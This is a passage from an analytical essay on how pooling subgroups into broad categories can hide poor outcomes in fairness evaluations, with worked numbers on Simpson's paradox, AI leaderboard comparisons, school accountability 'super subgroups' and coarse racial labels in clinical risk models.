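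Population weights prevent the packing problem. The four groups keep 40% of the weight whether the form lists them together or apart, and the score at p = −1 stays at 0.48. Population weights don't prevent cracking, which hides low welfare by averaging. An "other" category often has both problems, since it tends to hold groups that are small and unlike one another.

### The partner that hides a subgroup best

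With population weights, a short formula shows which merges to worry about. Suppose two subgroups make up shares a and b of the population. Multiplying the variance of welfare inside their joint category by the category's own share of the population, a + b, gives the variance that the merge removes from view:

(a × b)/(a + b) × (welfare gap)².

For the three possible pairs in the running example, the results are:

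| Merge | Variance hidden | Score at p = −1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.583 | 0.20 |
| X with Y | 0.002 | 0.585 | 0.20 |
| X with Z | 0.021 | 0.679 | 0.62 |
| Y with Z | 0.029 | 0.690 | 0.68 |

The fraction in the formula always lies between half the smaller share and the full smaller share. For a small subgroup like Z, the partner's size can therefore change the result by at most a factor of two, while the gap is squared. Merging Z with Y, the best-served subgroup, hides Z's low welfare the most, even though X is larger.

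The other group's size matters more under max-min, because only the category's average counts. If Z shares a category with an equally large group at 0.8, the average is 0.50. The average rises to 0.68 if the other group is four times as large as Z, and to 0.74 if it is nine times as large.

### How much room the drawer has

Whoever chooses the categories can often determine the result. Suppose an evaluation sorts four subgroups of equal size, with welfare of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, into two categories of two. There are three ways to pair them.

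| Pairing | Category averages | Lowest category | Score at p = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 with 0.7, 0.5 with 0.3 | 0.8 and 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.53 |
| 0.9 with 0.5, 0.7 with 0.3 | 0.7 and 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 with 0.3, 0.7 with 0.5 | 0.6 and 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 |

The worst-off subgroup's welfare is 0.3 in every case, and the score at p = −1 is 0.51 before any subgroups are merged. Merging subgroups with similar welfare hides the least, while merging the best served with the worst served raises the apparent minimum from 0.3 to 0.6 and makes all the merged categories appear equally well off.

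The number of ways to group subgroups into categories grows very fast as subgroups are added. Three subgroups allow five partitions, four allow 15 and ten allow 115,975. Even if the evaluator wants exactly five categories from ten subgroups, there are 42,525 ways to form them. Most of these would look absurd, but the evaluator needs only one defensible scheme that happens to give a good score. With language communities, for example, the evaluator could plausibly group by geography, language family, script, number of speakers or national income.

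An evaluator may not need to search for a division that hides the badly served groups. The ten equal groups from the earlier example, six at 0.8 and four at 0.3, can be divided into two categories of five in 126 ways. In 60 of these, each category contains two badly served groups, so both average 0.60. Another 60 give averages of 0.50 and 0.70. Only six put all four badly served groups together, and even those give 0.40 and 0.80, because the fifth group in the lower category is well served. A random division would therefore produce equal averages nearly half the time. Categories unrelated to how well the system serves people tend to crack the badly served groups.

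### Chosen or inherited

An evaluator who sees the four results and then pairs 0.9 with 0.3 acts much as Texas did in District 23, where the Court's opinion observed that the state took away the Latinos' opportunity "because Latinos were about to exercise it". If the evaluator instead inherits the pairing from an old form, there is no such intent, but the published score is the same and a developer who optimises it will neglect the same people. Kearns and colleagues describe fairness gerrymandering as "intentional or inadvertent".

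American law has gone back and forth on whether the equivalent difference should matter. Congress rejected an intent test for Section 2 in 1982, and the Senate report that the U.S. Supreme Court relied on in *Gingles* said such a test "asks the wrong question". *Callais* has largely brought intent back. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026), challengers now lose unless they can rule out the possibility that partisan aims produced the district lines.

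A standard like that would catch few merges in evaluation, because small samples, old forms and the wish to match last year's report can each explain almost any category. The numbers seldom prove intent either, since an evaluator who chose blindly among the three pairings would pick the most flattering one a third of the time. When the categories were chosen is better evidence, because nobody can tailor them to results that don't yet exist. Only the effect matters to someone who just wants to know how the system serves Z, but intent matters in deciding whether to trust the same evaluator's next report.

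O'Connor pointed out that no court can call a group's voting strength diluted without some idea of its undiluted level. She listed several possible baselines: a share of seats proportional to the group's numbers, the result under some normal map, or the most seats that any feasible map would give it. Under *Callais*, the baseline is the opportunity that results from the state's own permissible criteria. By the equivalent standard in evaluation, Z loses nothing when ordinary record-keeping groups it with Y.

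A more natural baseline for a power mean is the score with every measurable subgroup listed separately. This score is well defined once someone has fixed the list of subgroups, but critics can abuse the choice of list as easily as evaluators can. Kearns and colleagues note that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. A critic who defines subgroups after seeing the errors can therefore always find a group that was treated unfairly, so critics and evaluators should both have to settle the groups in advance.

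### Where elections are a poor guide

Elections have a winning threshold, so a voting bloc that slips from 51% of a district to 49% can lose everything. Packing wastes a group's votes by putting it far above that threshold, and cracking wastes them by keeping it below. Power means have no threshold. If Z slips from 51% to 49% of a category it shares with Y, the category's average rises from 0.494 to 0.506, and Z's influence on the score changes only slightly. Someone drawing categories therefore has no threshold to aim for, and the damage grows smoothly with the welfare gap and varies smoothly with the subgroups' shares.

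Packing can even help the badly off under max-min. If the four groups at 0.3 have a category of their own, its average of 0.30 is the visible minimum, and the developer can raise the score only by raising that average. If each of them instead shares a category with one group at 0.8, the lowest category average is 0.55, which hides their low welfare. Packing can also help a group in elections, as the safe seat in O'Connor's first plan shows, but that seat carries only one of the council's four votes, whereas the lowest category determines the entire max-min score.

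This protection applies only to the pooled groups' average welfare. If the groups' welfare levels are 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5, the category still averages 0.3, and the group at 0.1 gets no priority over the group at 0.5.

Whoever defines the categories in an evaluation also has more freedom than a legislature drawing electoral districts. Districts must have roughly equal populations, which limits how many people a map can pack into one of them. Evaluation categories can be any size, so under equal weights an "other" category counts the same whether it holds 2% of the population or 40%.

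Finally, every seat one group wins in O'Connor's town is a seat another group loses, but a developer may be able to improve a system for Z without making it worse for X or Y. If the improvement takes few enough resources, it will be worth making even under the merged objective. Dilution does the most harm where the developer has to choose between groups, because effort, data or model capacity used for Z is not available for anyone else.

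## When pooled figures reverse the comparison between groups or models

In the running example, merging Y with Z hides a low number in a respectable average. Pooling can also reverse a comparison, so that a system has a higher average than its rival even though it serves every subgroup worse.

Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by Edward Simpson, although Karl Pearson and Udny Yule had described similar effects about 50 years earlier. A *Simpson reversal* is a comparison that points one way in every subgroup and the other way in the pooled figures. Reversal in all the subgroups is what distinguishes the paradox, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021). Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, for example, a larger share of patients died in Italy than in China, yet within every age group the share was larger in China.

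In the earlier choice between two policies, the policy that lost under the merged objective was better for Z but worse for Y. Y's loss outweighed Z's gain in the average, so this was ordinary *masking* rather than a reversal.

### Why equal shares rule out a reversal

Suppose systems A and B serve the same subgroups. Subgroup i has welfare aᵢ under A and bᵢ under B, and makes up a share sᵢ of A's sample and tᵢ of B's. If the shares are the same for both systems, the difference between their averages is

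A − B = Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ).

If A is worse for every subgroup, every bracket is negative. The shares are never negative and sum to 1, so the total is negative and A must have the lower average.

If the shares differ, the difference has two parts:

A − B = Σ sᵢ(aᵢ − bᵢ) + Σ (sᵢ − tᵢ)bᵢ.

The first sum compares how well A and B serve each subgroup, weighted by A's shares. The second is the effect of the mix. A reversal occurs only if the mix effect has the opposite sign and is larger in size. The mix effect is zero if B serves all subgroups equally well, so a reversal requires welfare to differ between B's subgroups, as well as a difference in shares between A and B. If A's best-served subgroup is worse off than B's worst-served one, A's pooled figure will be lower than B's whatever the mix.

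The result also holds for the power mean. If the subgroup shares are the same, lowering every subgroup's welfare lowers every category's average, however the evaluator draws the categories, and so lowers the score at any p. Merging alone can hide a trade-off in which some subgroups gain and others lose, but it can never make a system win if it is worse for every subgroup.

Reversals are rare in random data, occurring no more than 3% of the time in simulations cited by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Real datasets offer many more chances to find a reversal, because an analyst can split them by dozens of attributes. Some of these reversals are duplicates, since two attributes may divide the records in the same way. Yang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Finding Non-Redundant Simpson's Paradox from Multidimensional Data*, found that 20% to 48% of the reversals in their real datasets were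 redundant.

### Admissions at Berkeley

The best-known example is in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975). For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. At equal admission rates, it would have admitted 277 more women.

Each department made its own admissions decisions, so the researchers looked for the ones responsible for the overall gap. Of the 85 departments, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, with a combined shortfall of 26. Six admitted significantly fewer men than expected, with a combined shortfall of 64. The overall gap arose because women tended to apply to departments that were hard for anyone to enter. They were almost two-thirds of the applicants to English but only 2% of those to mechanical engineering. When the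 researchers calculated the expected numbers department by department, they found that Berkeley had admitted 60 more women than expected.

"Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions: Data from Berkeley" illustrates the mechanism with two invented departments. "Machismatics" admits half the men and half the women who apply, and "social warfare" admits a third of each. Most men apply to the first and most women to the second, so the university admits 45% of men and 38% of women even though neither department treats them differently.

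Berkeley is a looser case than its fame suggests. Freedman, Pisani and Purves (1998), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, a textbook treatment with the same title, give figures for the six largest departments, which together admitted 45% of men and 30% of women. Women had the higher rate in four of the six and men in the other two, so the comparison did not reverse in every department. (Many retellings add that someone sued the university. The author of *Simpson's Paradox and Statistical Urban Legends* (2016) went looking for the court's opinion and concluded that there had been no such case.)

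### The wrong category looks worst off

A reversal can make an inequality-averse objective prioritize the wrong people. Suppose P and Q are two language communities of equal size, each with urban and rural members.

| | Urban welfare | Rural welfare | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.8 (20% of P) | 0.4 (80% of P) | 0.48 |
| Q | 0.7 (80% of Q) | 0.3 (20% of Q) | 0.62 |

Group Q gets worse service than group P in both the city and the countryside, and Q's rural members are the worst off of all. But Q is mostly urban and service is better in the city, so Q's average is higher than P's. A max-min objective over the two averages therefore rewards only improvements for P.

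If the developer improves rural service for P until the two averages are equal, P's rural welfare rises from 0.4 to 0.575. Under the objective, the groups are now perfectly equal at 0.62, but the rural gap between P and Q has grown from 0.1 to 0.275. A milder objective, with p = −1, has the same problem: a small gain to someone in P counts 1.67 times as much as the same gain to someone in Q. If all four subgroups were listed, a gain to a rural member of Q would instead count 1.78 times as much as the same gain to a rural member of P.

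P still deserves the developer's attention, because its average is lower and four-fifths of the people with poor rural service belong to it. But the developer can't tell from P's lower average where the worst-off people are, or which community the system treats worse in similar circumstances.

### The wrong model wins

Pooled figures can also lead evaluators to choose the wrong model. Suppose they test models A and B on different samples of users, each with an easy-to-serve subgroup and a hard-to-serve one.

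| | Easy subgroup | Hard subgroup | Sample mix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.80 | 0.30 | 50% / 50% | 0.55 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.25 | 90% / 10% | 0.70 |

A is better for both subgroups by 0.05, but B's pooled figure is higher by 0.15. B's larger share of users from the easy subgroup raises its pooled figure by 0.20, four times what it loses through worse service. A less lopsided sample could also reverse the ranking, since B overtakes A once the easy subgroup passes 60% of B's sample. Collecting more data does not help, because even with a million users per model, the evaluator would only become more certain of the wrong ranking.

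Samples can differ like this when companies survey their own customers, or when a model launches in some countries before others. People can also create these differences deliberately. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *Leaderboard Hacking*, show that on public leaderboards where users choose the prompts, adding enough prompts in a language that suits a model can move it well up the ranking.

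### When badly served users leave

The mix of subgroups within one category can also change over time, and bad service can cause the change. Suppose the merged category has 40 people from Y and 10 from Z, the system gets slightly worse for both subgroups, and half of Z stops using it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Y | 0.80 (40 people) | 0.78 (40 people) |
| Z | 0.20 (10 people) | 0.15 (5 people) |
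| Category average | 0.68 | 0.71 |

This is a full Simpson reversal. Service declined for everyone, but the average rose because fewer of the people with the worst service were there to be counted.

*Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018) models what happens when a developer retrains a model on the users who remain. In one version, users leave in proportion to the errors they suffer. Ordinary training minimises the average error, so a group that shrinks has less influence on the next model, which may then serve it worse and drive out more of its members. A system that starts out fair can become unfair this way. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019) also describes conditions under which this loop reinforces itself. Both papers assume a rule for when users leave, so neither shows how often the loop occurs in practice.

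Listing Z separately is only a partial defence, because scores can still rise when members of Z leave. Suppose half of Z leaves and everyone's welfare stays as it was in the running example. If the weights come from current users, the fine score at p = −1 rises from 0.583 to 0.649. Max-min stays at 0.20 until the last member of Z leaves, then jumps to 0.70. To prevent this, the evaluator has to take the weights from the population the system is supposed to serve.

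Even then, the people who stay may not be representative of the original group. If half of Z was at 0.3 and half at 0.1, and the second half left, a survey of the remaining users would put Z at 0.3. Giving Z its original weight cannot correct that figure, because the survey no longer includes the people who would have lowered it.

### A bias study that invokes the paradox

A recent study of language models shows why it matters to distinguish reversal from masking. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) asked whether training a model to be fairer about gender makes it less fair about other attributes, an effect known as bias spillover. They trained three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters using direct preference optimisation, which teaches a model to favour one answer over another. The training data were 3,847 gender questions from BBQ, a benchmark of multiple-choice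 questions about social stereotypes.

Half the questions in BBQ are ambiguous. One mentions a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is good at the job, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. The other half include enough information to choose. The researchers also took 864 questions about transgender people out of the gender category and scored them separately, in case combining them with the other gender questions hid a difference.

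When both kinds of question were pooled, accuracy rose on every attribute in all three models, by an average of 14.5 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 7.6 for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.7 for Qwen 2.5 7B. When the two kinds were separated, the results for questions about physical appearance were less encouraging.

| Change in accuracy, in points | Ambiguous | With enough information | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
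| Mistral 7B | −11.0 | +25.1 | +6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −14.3 | +20.3 | +3.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −2.4 | +8.8 | +3.2 |

These results are an example of masking, though Paraschou and colleagues connect them to Simpson's paradox. Accuracy fell on one kind of question and rose on the other, and the pooled figure lies between the two changes. In a reversal, both kinds would have gotten worse while the pooled figure improved, and the design makes that nearly impossible. Qwen answered 788 questions of each kind both before and after training, so its pooled change is the average of the two changes. Mistral's mix shifted slightly because it gave more answers in the required format after training. This slightly reduced its pooled gain, which would have been 7.1 points with equal numbers of each kind.

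The finding still matters because, after training, all three models were more likely to pick a person when they had no grounds to, which is when a stereotype can most influence the answer. Accuracy alone does not show whether the wrong answers followed the stereotype. Averaged over all the attributes, accuracy on ambiguous questions rose by about 3 points in each model, so an evaluator who separated the two kinds of question but pooled the attributes would also have missed the decline. Because the mix of questions was already fixed, correcting it would not have revealed the decline, which showed only in separate figures for each attribute and kind of question.

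### Fixing the shares

As the proof implies, a real reversal can be removed by averaging every system over the same subgroup shares. Statisticians call this *standardisation*. The evaluator chooses reference shares rᵢ, measures welfare uᵢ in each subgroup, and reports Σ rᵢuᵢ for each system. Model A then beats Model B by 0.05 whatever the reference shares are. With half urban and half rural, P scores 0.60 and Q scores 0.50, so max-min now prioritises Q.

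Freedman and colleagues average the admission rates of Berkeley's six largest departments, weighting each department by its total number of applicants. This changes the admission rate from 45% to 39% for men and from 30% to 43% for women.

Evaluators of AI systems also use this method. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) studied how similarity between models affects votes on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard. It reweighted the votes to a common mix of prompts, using 24 combinations of difficulty, coding content, language and conversation turn. The similarity effects remained because related and unrelated models had already been getting similar prompts. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) adjusted HUMAINE votes from 23,404 people in the US and UK to match each country's census.

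Standardisation corrects for the mix of subgroups, but the pooled figure still hides differences between them. In the HUMAINE results, Mistral's Magistral Medium came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain, it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one. The overall ranking does not show these age differences, however closely its demographic mix matches the census. The statistical model also adds separate adjustments for age, ethnicity and politics, so it does not represent a preference found only in one combination of the three.

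Opposite errors can also cancel out. If one department admitted 50 women too few and another admitted 50 too many, as Bickel and colleagues imagine, their adjusted measure would show no bias. Standardisation makes Q the priority over P, but Q's standardised score of 0.50 is not its actual average, and it still hides the rural members at 0.3. To track people's real welfare, an objective must list the four subgroups separately, with their real shares.

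Small subgroups are also a problem because the reference shares can give a lot of weight to very little data. Only 25 women applied to the Berkeley department with the second-highest number of male applicants. They were about 1% of the women who applied to the six departments, but that department gets 13% of the weight in the standardised figure. Admitting two more or two fewer women there would change the women's standardised rate by about a percentage point. If a system has no users in a subgroup, there is no rate for that subgroup to reweight.

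The choice of reference shares can decide which system wins unless one system is better for everyone. BBQ's designers chose to split its questions evenly between ambiguous and answerable ones, but real users may ask a different mix. On the physical-appearance questions, training would have lowered Llama's pooled accuracy if more than about 59% of the questions had been ambiguous. The threshold is about 70% for Mistral and 78% for Qwen. Wu and Bodhwani argue that no averaging rule is correct for every purpose, and that evaluators should choose one that fits the quantity they claim to measure and report the uncertainty of estimates for small groups.

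### When the pooled figure is the right one

Split figures sometimes mislead when the pooled figure is right. Suppose half of a chatbot's conversations are short, with average user welfare of 0.9, and half are long, with an average of 0.5. A new version handles some of the easier long requests in a single reply, so those conversations now count as short. They make up 20% of all conversations, and their users' average welfare rises from 0.6 to 0.8. Nothing changes for anyone else. Yet the average falls to about 0.87 for short conversations and 0.43 for long ones, because the conversations that moved were above the long average and are now below the short one. The pooled average rises from 0.70 to 0.74, which correctly reflects the improvement.

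| | Short conversations | Long conversations | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 0.90 (50%) | 0.50 (50%) | 0.70 |
| New version | 0.87 (70%) | 0.43 (30%) | 0.74 |

The new version is worse for nobody, even though its averages are lower for both short and long conversations. The requests that moved from long conversations to short ones were above average for long conversations but below average for short ones, so moving them lowered both averages. Standardising to equal shares of short and long conversations would give the new version 0.65 and the old one 0.70, wrongly suggesting that the new version is worse.

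Similarly, the average verbal SAT score in the United States rose from 501 to 516 between 1992 and 2002, while the average fell at every high school grade listed, from A+ to C. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that grade inflation would produce this pattern. The best B students became A− students, which lowered the average in both groups, so the falling averages don't show that students were getting worse.

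Whether to compare within subgroups depends on what caused their mix to change. In *Understanding Simpson's Paradox*, Pearl (2013) states the theorem that an action that makes an outcome more likely in every subgroup must make it more likely overall, provided the action does not change the subgroups' relative sizes. A chatbot does not change its users' native languages, so an evaluator can usually compare models within each language. But it does change how long conversations last and who keeps using it, so splitting the data by those can remove part of the effect the evaluator wants to measure.

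The figures alone are not enough to decide whether to use the pooled or the split results. Pearl compares a drug trial split by patients' sex with one split by their blood pressure after treatment. The two trials could produce identical figures, but the split figures are the right guide in the first because the drug cannot change a patient's sex, while the pooled figures are right in the second because the drug may work by lowering blood pressure. Splitting the data more finely does not solve the problem either. Pearl describes a possible dataset in which students who smoke get higher grades than nonsmokers overall, lower grades when compared with nonsmokers of the same age, and higher grades again after a further adjustment for parents' income.

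Which Berkeley figure to use depends on the question. Department-level rates are the better evidence on whether admissions committees treated women fairly, if male and female applicants were equally qualified, as Bickel and colleagues assumed. They also concluded that upbringing and schooling had steered women towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Adjusting for department leaves out the effect of that steering, so it only partly answers whether women had the same chance as men of reaching graduate school. The same applies to P and Q if poverty or discrimination is why so many of P's members live where service is poor.

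We can find out how the system serves Q's rural members without any of these assumptions by measuring their welfare separately. Comparing two models is harder, but a developer who controls access can assign users to them at random. If the sample is large enough, both models then start with nearly the same share of every subgroup, including subgroups nobody recorded. The developer still has to follow up everyone assigned to each model, including people who stop using it.

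## What broad categories hid in schools and hospitals

Most of the examples of merging so far have used invented numbers. American schools provide a real case, because by 2016 at least 25 states rated schools partly on categories that pooled struggling students. In hospitals, no one's rating depended on the categories, but researchers could split them into subgroups and measure how well prediction models worked for each one.

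### How one subgroup could fail a school

The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in January 2002, required schools to test students in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school. All students were supposed to be proficient by 2014. Each school had to meet targets for its students as a whole and for subgroups defined by race and ethnicity, disability, English-learner status and poverty (measured by eligibility for free lunches). If a school missed the targets for a single subgroup, the whole school counted as "in need of improvement", according to Brookings' *Inequality and NAEP Score Gaps*. The penalties grew the longer a school kept that status, and the school could eventually be restructured.

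This rule resembles a max-min objective because a school could not make up for neglecting one group by doing well with another. But max-min rewards any gain to the worst-off category, while this law used pass marks, classing each student as proficient or not and each subgroup as meeting its target or not. A small improvement by a very weak reader usually did nothing for the school's rating. In this respect, the law was more like an election, which has a winning threshold, than a power mean.

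The subgroups also overlapped. A Hispanic English learner from a poor family counted towards three of them, so they did not form a partition.

A subgroup counted only if the school had enough students in it. Each state set its own minimum, which could be 50 or more, according to Ed Trust, a Washington organisation that advocates for poor and minority students.

### Pooling the groups

Critics called the 2014 goal unrealistic, and Congress could not agree on a replacement for the law. In February 2012 the Obama administration began to excuse states from parts of it in exchange for new academic standards, teacher evaluations and plans for the weakest schools. *Broad Changes Ahead as NCLB Waivers Roll Out* (Cavanagh and Klein, 2012) reports an official's estimate that at least nine of the first ten states to receive these waivers could now use some kind of *super subgroup*, a category that combines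 smaller groups of students.

By 2014, 43 states and the District of Columbia had waivers. *ESSA Means the End of How These States Use ‘Super Subgroups’* (Ujifusa, 2016) reports a survey of all 50 states in which 25 said they used super subgroups for federal purposes, 18 said they did not, and seven did not answer. The number of states using them was therefore between 25 and 32.

States built these categories in two ways. Some combined several of the law's subgroups, so that English learners, students with disabilities and students from poor families might share one figure. Others ignored these labels and grouped the lowest-scoring students in each school, such as the bottom quarter. Indiana formed its super subgroup this way.

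National test scores give some idea of how much the law's subgroups differed. Brookings reports that in fourth-grade reading in 2011, students eligible for free lunches averaged about 10% below white students, or roughly two-thirds of a standard deviation. The gap was about 18% to 20% for English learners and students with disabilities. Because students from poor families usually outnumber the other two groups, a pooled average tends to be closest to theirs and makes the other two groups' scores look higher than they are. But all three groups scored well below white students, so pooling them hides less than merging Y with Z, which puts the worst-served subgroup in the same category as the best-served one.

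Grouping students by score hides the least inequality because the students in each group have similar scores. But a principal who sees a low average for the bottom quarter can't tell whether those students need English lessons or support for a disability. The students in the bottom quarter may also change from year to year, so a rise in its average doesn't necessarily mean that any particular student has improved.

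### What critics and defenders each got right

Suppose a state sets a proficiency target of 45% and counts only groups of at least 30 students. Pooling changes the results for these two schools in opposite directions.

| | Large school | Small school |
|---|---|---|
| English learners | 40 students, 65% proficient | 20 students, 40% proficient |
| Students with disabilities | 40 students, 30% proficient | 20 students, 30% proficient |
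| Result with separate groups | Fails | Passes, because neither group counts |
| Result with one pooled group | Passes, at 47.5% | Fails, at 35% |

Critics worried about schools like the large one. Amy Wilkins of Ed Trust told Cavanagh and Klein that a school could now "move one subgroup and leave the rest behind". Raul Gonzalez of the National Council of La Raza, a Latino advocacy group, said nobody would know whether extra support for English learners was working if their results disappeared into a larger figure. Brookings also says that a low pooled score triggers an intervention without showing which students need it.

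Defenders of pooling were thinking of schools like the small one. Arne Duncan, the education secretary, said that the states' new systems would cover "many, many more children", including minority students and students with disabilities. Wilkins accepted that pooling had this advantage, and Ed Trust called it a compelling reason to use the new categories. Minimum sizes exempted a lot of schools. When Ohio cut its minimum from 30 students to 15, the number of schools accountable for Latino students rose from 436 to 902, according to All4Ed's *Ensuring Every Student Matters* (2018). A state could therefore reach many of these schools by lowering its minimum, without pooling subgroups.

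Pooling only partly protects the small groups it includes. The small school can reach its target by raising English learners from 40% to 60% while doing nothing for students with disabilities. Ed Trust's *Some states “showed real courage” in the effort to move the needle* (2013) makes the same point with the same two groups and adds that few states had put safeguards in place.

An Education Department official had replied to the critics that individual subgroups would keep their own targets and that states would still face sanctions for missing them. A year later, Ed Trust found that most states had set ambitious goals for their subgroups but had not made those goals count in school ratings. Under New Mexico's plan, a school could earn an A while consistently missing its goals for Native American students. In Indiana, a school could earn only bonus points for its low-scoring group, and it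 could earn just as many for growth among everyone else. Minnesota, by contrast, made subgroup results a significant part of the rating. Publishing a group's results separately therefore did not guarantee that they affected a school's rating.

Congress sided with the critics in 2015, when it replaced No Child Left Behind with the Every Student Succeeds Act. The new law barred states from using super subgroups in place of individual ones for federal accountability. The waivers expired in August 2016, and the new system took full effect in the 2017–18 school year.

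### Did pooling change anything for students?

Research on the waivers doesn't isolate the effect of pooling. Brookings found that most of the score gaps between white students and five other groups narrowed in the early 2000s and stopped narrowing around 2010. Brookings treats this pattern as a reason to worry about the waivers, but says it doesn't show that they caused the change. The timing is a reason to doubt that they did, since the first states received waivers about two years after the narrowing stopped.

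Hemelt and Jacob (2016) studied Michigan, where the waiver system designated the lowest-performing schools and those with the largest gaps between subgroups. They compared schools just on either side of the cut-offs, which should be alike in most other ways. Neither designation had a noticeable effect on staffing, the mix of students or achievement. *The Implications of No Child Left Behind’s Waivers for Contemporary School Improvement* (2026) looks at waiver states more widely and finds that schools designated for improvement did slightly worse (0.044 standard deviations) than undesignated ones.

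Both studies examine what happened after a state flagged a school. Any harm from pooling would mostly have come earlier, through changes in which schools the state flagged. Neither study compares the schools that pooling brought into the system with those it kept from being flagged, which is what critics and defenders disagreed about.

In 2004 California added students with disabilities to its list of subgroups. *Does NCLB Improve the Achievement of Students With Disabilities?* compares schools that had just enough of these students for the subgroup to count separately with schools that had slightly too few, and finds no effect on the students' achievement. If counting a group separately doesn't help it, merging it into a broader category can't hurt it much. But similar comparisons have found small gains for students in subgroups that counted, so the California result alone isn't enough to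 conclude that the categories were irrelevant.

A direct test would compare similar schools, some of which counted the same groups separately and others together. The waivers are poorly suited to this because they changed so much at once, including standards, targets, teacher evaluations and help for weak schools. These studies also contain no evidence that any school deliberately exploited a pooled average, and Ed Trust's warnings were about what the rules permitted.

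### Inside four racial categories

Medical records in the United States often contain only a broad racial label, so Indian and Chinese patients both appear as "Asian". *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance* (Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023) examined what such labels hide, using records of 418,000 visits by 201,000 patients to a Boston emergency department. Patients there could register under a broad label such as Asian or a more specific one such as Chinese, which gave the study four coarse groups (White, Black, Hispanic/Latino and Asian) and 26 granular ones.

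They tested five risk scores. Two of them, NEWS and CART, are simple formulas from earlier clinical research that use a patient's age and vital signs. The researchers trained the other three themselves, one for each of these outcomes:

- admission to hospital, which followed about 45% of visits
- death in hospital, or a transfer to intensive care within 12 hours (about 6%)
- a return to the emergency department within 72 hours of discharge (about 3%)

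They measured performance in four ways. The false positive rate is the share of patients without the outcome whom a model wrongly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of patients with the outcome whom it misses. The other two, the area under the ROC curve and the area under the precision-recall curve, measure how well a model ranks patients by risk. The latter tends to be higher when the outcome is more common.

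The 26 groups, three outcomes and four measures give 312 comparisons for the trained models. At the usual 5% threshold, about 16 would look significant by chance. To guard against this, the researchers multiplied every p-value by 312, a strict adjustment called the Bonferroni correction. They also repeated the training and testing on 1,000 random splits of the data.

For each combination of coarse group, outcome and measure, Movva and colleagues checked whether at least one granular group differed significantly from the coarse group as a whole. At least one did in 34 of the 48 combinations, including all 12 for the false positive rate but only six for the area under the ROC curve.

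The researchers also compared how much performance varied within and between the coarse groups. For nine of the 12 pairs of outcome and measure, the standard deviation was larger within the groups, sometimes more than twice as large. An audit that compared only the four coarse groups would have missed much of this variation. Because small groups produce noisier estimates, which could inflate the spread within coarse groups, the researchers repeated the comparison with coarse groups cut down to the average size of the granular ones. The spread was still larger within coarse groups than between them for the same nine pairs.

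This comparison weights every granular group equally, whatever its size. Weighting by population would make the spread within the White category much smaller, because most of its patients belong to one granular group. The choice of weights therefore partly determines whether the hidden differences exceed the visible ones.

Broad categories hid differences in calibration, which is how closely predicted risks match actual frequencies. Across all patients, predicted risks were off by an average of 2.5 percentage points for admission and less than 0.3 points for the other two outcomes. Most coarse groups had similar errors. But for eight of the 12 pairs of coarse group and outcome, at least one granular group had a significantly different error from the coarse group as a whole.

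### Brazilian patients in the White category

The precision-recall measure was significantly worse for Brazilian patients than for White patients as a whole on all three outcomes. Brazilian patients made 1,466 of about 244,000 visits in the White category, or 0.6%. If a model's accuracy for them fell by 10 percentage points, accuracy for the category would fall by only 0.06 points.

The researchers followed census guidelines and counted Brazilian patients as White, a classification some scholars dispute. If Brazilian patients had been counted as Hispanic/Latino, they would have made about 4% of that category's visits, and the same fall in accuracy would have lowered its figure by 0.4 points. That is more than six times the effect on the White category's figure, but probably still too small for anyone to notice.

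Part of the Brazilian gap may come from the measure. A model that guesses at random gets a precision-recall score equal to the frequency of the outcome, and Brazilian patients needed admission less often than other White patients. Some difference could therefore appear even if the model ranked both groups equally well. The area under the ROC curve doesn't have this weakness, and on that measure no granular group in the White category differed significantly for admission or for the most serious outcomes. The admission model still missed more of the Brazilian patients who needed admission, though it raised fewer false alarms.

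Other broad categories also contained outliers. Among Hispanic/Latino patients, the admission model worked less well for those who registered as South American, Colombian or Mexican, and better for Salvadorans. Results for Korean and Southeast Asian patients often differed from those for other Asian patients. The older clinical formulas had much the same pattern. Across the granular groups, the NEWS formula's precision-recall scores for admission and the most serious outcomes correlated at about 0.9 with those of the trained models, so the differences were not limited to one way of building a model.

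The size of a granular group had no significant correlation with performance for either admission or the most serious outcomes, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the differences in performance well. The groups differed in how often they had each outcome, in what illnesses they had and in what a given symptom implied about their risk. Hypothyroidism, for example, was almost three times as common among Indian patients as among other Asian patients. Within three of the four coarse categories, even the urgency score that a nurse assigns on arrival related differently to later deterioration from one granular group to another.

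### Patients with only a coarse label

The 26 groups are less detailed than they look, because many records contained only the coarse label. This was the case for 92% of visits by White patients, 83% by Black patients, 39% by Asian patients and 9% by Hispanic/Latino patients. Some of these people may not identify with a narrower group, while others may not have found theirs on the form or known they could name it.

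Within each broad category, Movva and colleagues treated patients who gave only the coarse label as a separate granular group, but that group may itself combine several subgroups. Black patients who gave only the coarse label had more existing illnesses than those who registered as Cape Verdean, African or Caribbean, perhaps because the latter were more likely to be immigrants, who tend to be healthier. The study treats the 117,000 White patients who gave only the coarse label as one group, so it cannot detect any differences among them.

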